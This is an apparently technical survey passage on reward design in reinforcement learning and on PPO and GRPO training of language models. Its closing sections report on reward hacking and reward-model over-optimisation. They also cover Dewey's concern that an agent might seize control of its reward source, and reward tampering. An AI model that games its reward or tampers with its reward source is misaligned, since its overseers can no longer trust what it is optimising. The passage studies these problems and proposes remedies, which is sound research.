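In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues showed that if a designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't always give the acceptable policies higher utilities. They also found efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

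One type of counterexample has two states and two actions, X and Y, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. In the simplest version, every action leads to the other state. Each policy's utility is then the sum of the contributions from its actions in the first and second states. Name each policy by those two actions, in that order. The utilities of XY and YX add up to the same total as those of XX and YY, because both pairs use each action once in each state. XY and YX therefore can't both have higher utilities than XX and YY.

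This goal violates the fifth axiom, because the better action in the second state depends on the action in the first. Adding the previous action to the state fixes this, since a reward can then depend on whether the two actions differ.

In the other type, the agent stays in the first state forever, but the designer accepts only policies that would take a particular action in the second state. Two policies that differ only in the second state produce identical histories, so they receive the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal should be about what happens, so it can't distinguish between these policies.

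Their reply depends on how one defines a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the assumptions that connect preferences about policies to preferences about outcomes as one natural choice among several. (Abel is an author of all three papers.) If someone might carry a robot into a room it would otherwise never enter, a designer might reasonably care what it would do there. The model should then give that event some probability, and the two policies would produce different histories.

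### Objections to a single scale

Of the axioms, completeness leaves the least room for doubt about values. Someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, yet not find them equally good. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the choice, but it often doesn't when values are hard to compare. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and cite versions of utility theory without completeness. Their theorem shows only that goals must be complete for a reward to represent them, not that all goals must be complete. An agent without complete preferences still has to act, but its choice between two incomparable options need not reveal a preference.

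Another objection is that a single number can't combine different aims. A self-driving taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and economical. One alternative is a lexicographic ranking, which compares options on safety first and considers punctuality only if they are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes axioms for decision processes that use such rankings. These rankings violate the axiom of continuity, because no reduction in travel time, however large, can compensate for even a tiny increase in risk. If every trip carried some risk and staying parked carried none, the taxi would never drive. To satisfy continuity, the designer has to state how much extra risk is acceptable for a given saving in time, which is uncomfortable but hard to avoid if the taxi is to be used.

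A designer can also set a limit on one quantity and maximise another. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 1. Plan A earns 3 at a cost of 1, plan B earns 10 at a cost of 2, and plan C earns nothing and costs nothing. A is better than B because B is over the limit. But suppose the agent tosses a coin and follows C on heads. Following A on tails then earns 1.5 on average, while following B on tails earns 5 at an average cost of exactly 1, which is within the limit. B is now the better choice for tails, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such constraints don't always fit their definition of a goal.

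The axiom reveals a weakness in the constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that a limit on average cost lets an agent offset rare catastrophes with frequent, excessive caution. A limit meant to prevent catastrophes should depend on the cost of each episode, so the agent must again consider its past when choosing actions.

### When earlier rewards change the best action

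Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, so each additional unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. In its last decision, it can take a reward of 40 for certain or accept an even chance of 0 or 100.

| Already earned | Utility of taking 40 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √40 = 6.32 | (√0 + √100)/2 = 5 |
| 1,000 | √1,040 = 32.25 | (√1,000 + √1,100)/2 = 32.39 |

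The agent should take the 40 if it has earned nothing and gamble if it has already earned 1,000. The two choices are equally good if it has earned 22.5. An agent that maximises expected reward always gambles, because the gamble's expected reward is 50. Replacing each reward with its square root doesn't help, because the agent would then always take the 40. No policy that depends only on the original state can make the right choice in both cases.

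The solution is to add the running total, z, to the state. The reward for a step that earns x becomes √(z + x) − √z, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. With z = 1,000, taking the 40 is worth 0.63 and the gamble is worth 0.77 on average. The Bellman equation and the learning methods based on it then work again.

Very few utilities of the total avoid the need for this memory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite a proof that only the total itself and exponential functions do. To see why an exponential works, take u = 1 − e^(−cG), where G is the total reward without discounting and c is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk. If the first reward is x and the rest add up to G′, then

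u = (1 − e^(−cx)) + e^(−cx) × (1 − e^(−cG′))

This has the form r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with e^(−cx) as the discount. With c = 0.01, the 40 is worth 0.330 and the gamble 0.316. Earlier rewards multiply both values by the same factor, so the agent takes the 40 however much it has already earned. If rewards can be negative, the discount can exceed 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow.

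With discounting, the agent can divide the running total by γ at each step to keep past and future rewards on the same scale. The proof that this works for a broad class of utilities requires their slope to be bounded. It doesn't cover the square root, which becomes infinitely steep at zero.

### What a larger state costs

If totals are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, including the total in the state multiplies the number of states in a table by 1,001. The agent also visits each combination of state and total less often, so it learns more slowly unless a function approximator can generalise between similar totals.

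The extra input can also be useful. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents for simulated safety tasks with a running record of reward and cost as part of the state. The cost budget enters through this record, so a user can change the budget after training. The agents matched or outperformed the comparison methods in all six speed-limit tasks and did much better in all 16 navigation tasks. In one of these tasks, a version that limited only the average cost sometimes incurred more than twice the budgeted cost. Penalising only the cost above the budget made large overruns rarer but slightly lowered the return.

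Other aims need much more memory than one total. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, study utilities that depend on how often the agent visits each state, such as how evenly a robot explores a set of rooms. They extend the state with a running record of discounted visits. Each visit counts for less than the previous one, so the record shows when each visit happened and therefore identifies the whole history. As a result, the number of states grows combinatorially with the number of steps.

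They search ahead from the current state instead of solving for every state, which means searching again for each decision. The method can trade average performance for protection against bad outcomes. In a 10 by 10 grid with squares where the agent could get stuck, the most cautious setting reduced the worst cost in 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48, but raised the average from 0.167 to 0.30.

Sometimes an agent needs only a short summary of its history to choose well, even when its aim depends on a long history. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) considers an agent that gets K attempts at a task and is scored on the best one. For example, an agent with two attempts might choose between a safe action that earns 0.5 with probability 0.9 and a risky one that earns 1 with probability 0.25. Both earn 0 otherwise. The best fixed plan uses each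 action once and has an expected score of 0.5875. If the agent instead starts with the safe action, then takes the risky one after a success or repeats the safe one after a failure, its expected score rises to 0.6075.

In general, the agent needs to remember only its current state, its place in the sequence of attempts, its best earlier score, and its total in the current attempt. Yet Poiani and colleagues prove that finding the exact best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. But finding a policy within a chosen error of the best takes polynomial time. Learning requires about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, because a rare high score matters more when the agent has many chances to get it.

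Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses the preferences themselves to derive the least information about the history that must be added to the state. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical situation, each future plan is as good after one as after the other, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. With the square-root utility, histories with the same total can share a state, but a different total generally requires a separate state. U-Tree looks for a similar grouping by testing which memories affect the expected return. Haskell's construction shows how much an agent must remember, which for some preferences is the entire history.

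## State utilities in the training of language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, developers treat the entire text so far, including the prompt and the unfinished answer, as the state and the next token as the action. The transition model is trivial because each action adds a token to the end of the text.

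The reward often comes only after the last token. In mathematics, for example, a program called a verifier checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In other tasks, a reward model gives the reward. Developers usually set γ = 1, so the length of an answer doesn't reduce its reward. With a verifier, the utility of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. If the model would finish it correctly in 30 out of 100 attempts, its utility is 0.3. A token's advantage is the change in this probability when the model adds the token.

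Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before the verifier gives its single number, so the credit assignment problem is severe.

### The critic in PPO

Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The actor is the language model. The critic is usually another copy of a language model, with a new last layer that outputs a utility estimate after each token.

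PPO uses each token's advantage to update the actor, but limits how far the token's probability can change. With the common limit of 20 percent, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote the answer, PPO stops pushing it up once it rises above 0.12, or down once it falls below 0.08.

PPO calculates the advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors from the current step onward:

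advantage at step t = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the TD error, and λ has the same role as in TD(λ). Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, each treated as one action. The critic's estimate is 0.4 for the prompt, 0.7 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the final answer is wrong. The TD errors are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, which give these advantages:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
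|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, the first step gets credit for raising the estimate, which is correct only if the estimate of 0.7 is accurate. With λ = 1, each step's advantage is the final reward minus the estimate before that step. The critic then serves only as a baseline and adds no bias, but the first step is penalized for a later mistake.

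### Why developers dropped the critic

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained without a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since then because critics use extra memory, complicate training and estimate utilities unreliably.

Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory because the critic is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three sets of weights in PPO: the current policy, a fixed reference copy of it, and the critic. Without the critic, two sets remain, and developers have one less network to train and tune.

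In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) investigated why the estimates were unreliable. When they trained a model on hard mathematics with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its scores fell. They found two causes.

One problem was that developers usually initialized the critic from a reward model, which learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer got longer, even when the language model had made no progress. This gave early tokens advantages that were too high, and the language model learned to write shorter answers.

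The other cause was the usual setting of λ = 0.95. A reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the critic learned almost entirely from its own inaccurate estimates.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the first problem by training the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before the main training. To fix the second, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Together, these changes raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0. A critic could therefore be used without the collapse, but by then many developers had already switched to a simpler method.

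### GRPO: the average of several answers

That method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average is a direct estimate of the starting state's utility, since every answer starts from that prompt and follows the same policy.

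Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the three wrong answers gets −0.58. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

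An average of four answers is a rough estimate. If the true utility is 0.25, the typical error is about 0.22 with four answers and still 0.11 with 16. The average also includes the answer being judged. With four answers, this makes the average update a quarter smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where the answers mostly agree. With 16 answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only correct one and +1 if half are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

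GRPO estimates the utility of the prompt but not of any later state. If a model reasons well for nine steps and makes a mistake in the tenth, all ten steps get the same negative advantage. Good steps appear in correct answers more often than bad ones do, so training still favors them on average, but this takes many answers.

### Value information without a critic

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that training without a critic still uses some information about later states. Training passes corrections backwards through the network, and a transformer's attention links each token to earlier ones, so a correction at one token also changes how the model represents the text before it.

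The researchers first consider an idealised model in which even choosing a token is a smooth calculation. They show that the backward signal at each state then equals, on average, the gradient of the state's utility, which is how much the utility would change if the state changed slightly. In a real model, choosing a token interrupts this calculation because one token can't change gradually into another. The researchers derive a limit on the resulting error, which is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

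An experiment tested the idea on 20 versions of a language model with 1 billion weights, saved at different points in its initial training. A score based on the strength of the signal and the room for improvement correlated at about 0.60 with how much each version gained from GRPO. But the model only had to copy one of four labels, each a single token, and the reward changed smoothly with its output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the signal can identify the mistake in a long answer, and GRPO would still give every token in that answer the same advantage.

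### Repairing PPO's critic

ByteDance's next system, VAPO, set out to show that a good critic could beat methods without one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the two earlier fixes and added a λ for the policy that depends on the answer's length, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With λ = 0.95, an advantage depends mainly on roughly the next 20 tokens, however long the answer is. VAPO sets α to 0.05, which makes this range about a twentieth of the answer's length. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998 and the range is about 500 tokens.

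VAPO also includes four changes that don't involve the critic. It allows larger increases in a token's probability, gives every token in a batch equal weight, trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and samples 16 answers per prompt. Yue and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights and removed each change in turn:

| Method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
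| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved form of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without larger probability increases | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |

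Three runs of the full VAPO system all reached peak scores of 60 or 61. The three changes to how VAPO learns and uses utilities are among the four that affected the score most. But imitating correct answers added about six points, so the critic accounts for only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that PPO with a carefully designed critic could match or beat a group-based method while sampling only one answer per prompt. Their critic learns from complete returns and can't predict a utility outside the range of possible rewards. Because developers need the critic only during training, it can also see the reference answer, which the policy can't. The result held for models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion weights.

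### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic reads an unfinished solution and immediately estimates its utility as a number. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this may not be enough computation. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each output, while some utility functions provably require many more sequential steps, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that unfinished mathematics solutions are this hard to judge.

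Their experiment is more direct evidence. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights to predict the utilities of one fixed policy, training each size ten times. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning about the unfinished solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10 to get the utility. It does this after each segment of the answer instead of each token. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a state's utility depends on who will finish the answer. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then practises with a reward of

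1 − (actual result − predicted utility)²

A prediction of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.91 if the answer is correct and 0.51 if it isn't. The critic maximizes its average reward by predicting the true probability of success. Training reduced the critic's mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.051. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 with the same prompt, which suggests that being good at mathematics isn't enough to predict how often another model will succeed.

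GenAC's errors were smaller than an ordinary critic's at every size, and they fell as its critic grew. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary critic.

The gain for the policy was modest. After training, a model with 8 billion weights averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared to 50.4 percent with Yuan and colleagues' critic and 50.2 percent with GRPO. Most of the improvement came from two of the benchmarks, and GRPO did better on AIME 2025. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

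### Critics that predict over bins

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only the critic's last layer and its training loss. The critic predicts probabilities for 101 bins instead of a single number. Farebrother and colleagues tested this method in games and robotics. The training target is a small bell curve around the observed return, so bins near the correct one also get some probability.

With this method, a mathematics model of 7 billion weights scored an average of 18.7 percent on five competitions, compared with 15.9 percent for PPO with an ordinary critic and 16.0 percent for DAPO. The model solved 48.1 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 38.5 percent with PPO. In a task that required searching for information, the method scored 47.1 percent and PPO scored 44.9 percent.

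In other versions of the critic, putting the whole target in a single bin gave 14.9 percent, splitting it between two neighbouring bins gave 17.6 percent, and using only two bins, for success and failure, gave 15.5 percent. Spreading the target over neighbouring bins therefore contributed more to the gain than switching to classification did.

The ordinary critic was overconfident about answers that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 problems, its average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and +0.23 for correct ones, so PPO put more weight on discouraging failures than on reinforcing successes. With the new critic, which uses bins, the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46. Its predictions were also closer to the success rates measured by completing each unfinished answer 256 times, with a squared error 19 percent lower. This is stronger evidence of accuracy than the balanced averages, which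 a critic that always predicted 0.5 would also produce. The tests cover only Qwen models with 4 billion to 7 billion weights.

A critic's estimates can be accurate on average but lack detail. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO's critics distinguish between answers but don't follow the rises and falls in utility within one answer, which the researchers call "value flattening". The main advantage critics are supposed to have over GRPO is that they can show which step went wrong. A flattened critic can't do this, though it can still provide a useful baseline.

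### When a critic is worth its cost

Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, the number of answers or episodes used for each update. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same rule for updating the policy and differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

Their explanation is based on the direction of each update. Let c measure how closely a method's average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Let ν measure the noise in a single episode's update. For a batch of B episodes, the expected match is about

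c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes, the match is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 episodes, and with 10,000 the match is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. A larger batch reduces noise but can't correct the bias from an inaccurate critic.

The experiments covered three kinds of task:

- **Control:** small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or make a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, move forward. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps, with a single reward at the end. Each setting had five runs.
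- **Mathematics:** a model with 3 billion weights answered in up to 4,096 tokens. Each setting had three runs.
- **Terminal agents:** a model with 4 billion weights completed computer tasks by typing commands, in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Each setting had one run.

PPO used VAPO's formula for λ, with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A smaller α means more bootstrapping. In a long episode, the complete return has a weight of only 0.00005 at the first step with α = 0.1, compared with 0.14 and 0.51 for the other two settings. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO took a lasting lead or drew level with PPO:

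| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
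| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps, its measured noise, ν, rose from 13 to 533 in the pendulum task and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's higher noise may not be due only to its more complex movements, because the two tasks also have different rewards.

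Heavy bootstrapping helped less as batches grew. In mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 scored 42.4 percent with batches of 4, while GRPO scored 40.3 percent. With batches of 4,096, it scored 46.9 percent and GRPO 48.1 percent, while the two versions of PPO with less bootstrapping matched GRPO. In the control tasks, turning bootstrapping off gave almost the same results as α = 1.5, so much of the critic's benefit there seems to come from providing a baseline for each state.

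These results are hard to reconcile with VAPO's ten-point lead, since VAPO bootstraps even more heavily and uses batches of 512. Its larger model, longer answers and other changes could all contribute to the difference.

For terminal agents, the critic helped most when batches were small. With 128 episodes per update, PPO at α = 0.5 averaged 33.8 percent on two benchmarks, compared with 29.1 percent for GRPO. With 2,048 episodes, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

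The critic also saved computation when the budget was small. PPO took an estimated 91 hours on one H100 graphics processor to score 33.8 percent, while GRPO took 342 hours, with batches of 512, to reach 32.9 percent. The estimates leave out about 50 hours of critic pretraining, shared by all the PPO runs, but PPO would still take less than half as long as GRPO with those hours included. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation. Producing the episodes took about 80 percent of GRPO's computation for terminal agents, so a critic becomes more attractive as episodes take more computation to produce.

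The evidence for terminal agents is the weakest part of the study. Each setting had only one training run, so the reported error margins cover repeated tests of the same trained model but not differences between training runs. The critic also saw each task's grading tests and target result, which GRPO couldn't use. In mathematics, hiding the reference answer from the critic made it much less accurate near the end of an answer but changed the policy's score by less than a point. Wei and colleagues didn't repeat this check for terminal agents. They used only one small language model for each kind of task, so the batch sizes at which GRPO catches up could differ for larger models.

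## Learning the reward from human choices

All the methods for learning utilities need a reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A person can still demonstrate the task or say which of two attempts is better. An agent can infer a reward from either, then use that reward to learn state utilities in the usual way.

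### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964. Ng and Russell first posed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward often describes a task much more briefly than a policy does, according to the same slides.

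Suppose a person can move freely between a kitchen and a hall, and always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let the reward per step be x in the kitchen and y in the hall, with γ = 0.9. Under this policy, the kitchen has a utility of 10x and the hall has a utility of y + 9x. The behaviour is optimal if the kitchen's utility is at least as large as the hall's, which means x ≥ y. Rewards of 1 and 0 meet this condition, but so do 5 and 4.9. A reward of zero everywhere also meets it, and more observations can't rule this reward out, because every policy then has a return of zero and all behaviour is optimal.

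Ng and Russell choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. The rewards must be bounded, or the margin could grow without limit. With bounds of −1 and 1, the answer is x = 1 and y = −1. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, to favour rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. In the example, the margins in the two states add up to 2(x − y), so any λ above 2 makes x = y = 0 the best answer again.

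Other methods allow for imperfect behaviour. Maximum-entropy methods assume that the probability of a course of action is proportional to e raised to the power of its return. If a person chooses the first of two options three times out of four, the first option's return is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward of zero would predict an even split, so it no longer fits the choices. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible reward and update these probabilities with each new observation of behaviour.

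Many rewards can still explain one person's behaviour in one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if behaviour has this kind of randomness, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

An agent that only has to copy an expert may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An agent that collects the same discounted total of each feature as the expert then gets the same return, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even if it never finds the expert's reward.

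### Comparing short clips

People can recognise a good backflip without being able to demonstrate one. Christiano and colleagues therefore learned the reward from comparisons. While the agent practised, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent's policy trained on the rewards it predicted. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

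e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Sums of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted chance of the first clip from 73 percent to 71. Without this assumption, a careless answer to an easy comparison would distort the rewards. The researchers left out pairs that people couldn't compare, so the model learned nothing about gaps in people's preferences.

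| Task | Human judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned substantially in most, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| HalfCheetah running on one leg | 800 | Learned to do it |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of each episode |

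A judgement took three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Each result with human judgements in the first two rows comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. In ordinary Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

People have to keep making judgements during training. When the researchers used only early comparisons in Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the true reward. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept rallies going indefinitely.

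### Reward models for language models

In language-model training, people choose between two complete answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. A reward model learns to score answers with the same formula, and PPO or GRPO trains the language model using those scores as rewards. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model:

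reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference)

If the new model is 20 times as likely as the reference to write an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

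A reward model is most reliable for answers like those that people compared. Training favours the answers that score highest, including those that do so by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing people with a "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its choices, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the gold score. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the gold score changed by about

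d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not the penalty's weight). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone.

Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can still stop a policy from moving too far from the reference.

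*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same decline when picking the best of many answers. It was worse when the proxy had learned from less data or from noisy labels. The gold score sometimes fell from the start and sometimes fell or stayed flat before rising at large numbers of samples, so no single formula fits every case. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the rise and fall also occurs when developers train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

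A reward model can hinder training even if it ranks the best answer first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer with a mediocre score. For example, if the current average score is 0.3, and the bad and best answers score 0.6 and 1, the policy may first move towards the bad answer and stay near it for a long time.

Most of this evidence comes from gold models. It shows how over-optimisation develops, but not how much optimisation human judgements can support.

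### Remedies for over-optimisation

One remedy is to optimise less, by stopping training early, limiting the KL divergence or choosing among sampled answers less strictly. In the 2025 experiments, a softer rule that sometimes picked lower-scoring answers could reach the same peak gold score as strict selection, and the score then stayed almost level. But it is hard to decide how soft the rule should be without access to the true reward.

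Another approach is to use several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 4 and 5, and all three score a second answer 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6, but if the developer subtracts the standard deviation, its score falls to 3.8 and the second answer ranks higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both averaging and penalties for uncertainty. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and earlier work cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

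Newer proposals also use uncertainty about the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens updates where the reward is likely wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead keeps updating the reward model with information from inside the policy, so the policy has no fixed target to exploit.

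The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining remedies, because limiting optimisation leaves a bad reward uncorrected, and even a better-shaped reward fails under unlimited optimisation. Developers also need new human judgements to check the result, since the reward model's score may keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to rewards themselves. A reinforcement learning agent's goal is to maximise reward, however it comes about, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might take control of the source of its rewards instead of doing what its designers wanted. Dewey proposed a value learner, which receives no reward. It keeps a probability for each possible utility function and chooses the action a that maximises

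Σₕ P(h|past,a) Σ_U P(U|h) U(h)

The outer sum runs over the complete histories h that could follow. The inner sum averages the utility of h over the utility functions U, weighting each U by its probability given h.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum essay, illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose each is equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is lowers utility by 0.1. If the drone uses its present average of the two utility functions, a delivery to either address is worth 0.5 even after it finds out, so finding out seems to lose 0.1 and gain nothing. A value learner expects 0.9 from finding out first, because it accounts for the fact that it will know the right utility function when it makes the delivery.

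*Value learners & wireheading* also notes that the inner sum gives one number for each history. A value learner is therefore equivalent to an agent with a single fixed utility function on histories, and its behaviour depends on the designer's rule for P(U|h). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains why this rule is hard to get right. The agent never observes the true utility, so it can't learn from data how people's choices relate to that utility. An agent whose rule assumes that people choose fairly rationally will also misinterpret choices it has tampered with.

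The formula also requires far too much computation to evaluate exactly. According to the essay, simple approximations can give the agent a reason to change itself. For example, an agent that looks only N steps ahead would want its next self to look only N − 1 steps ahead, so that both work towards the same moment.

### Agents that influence what they learn

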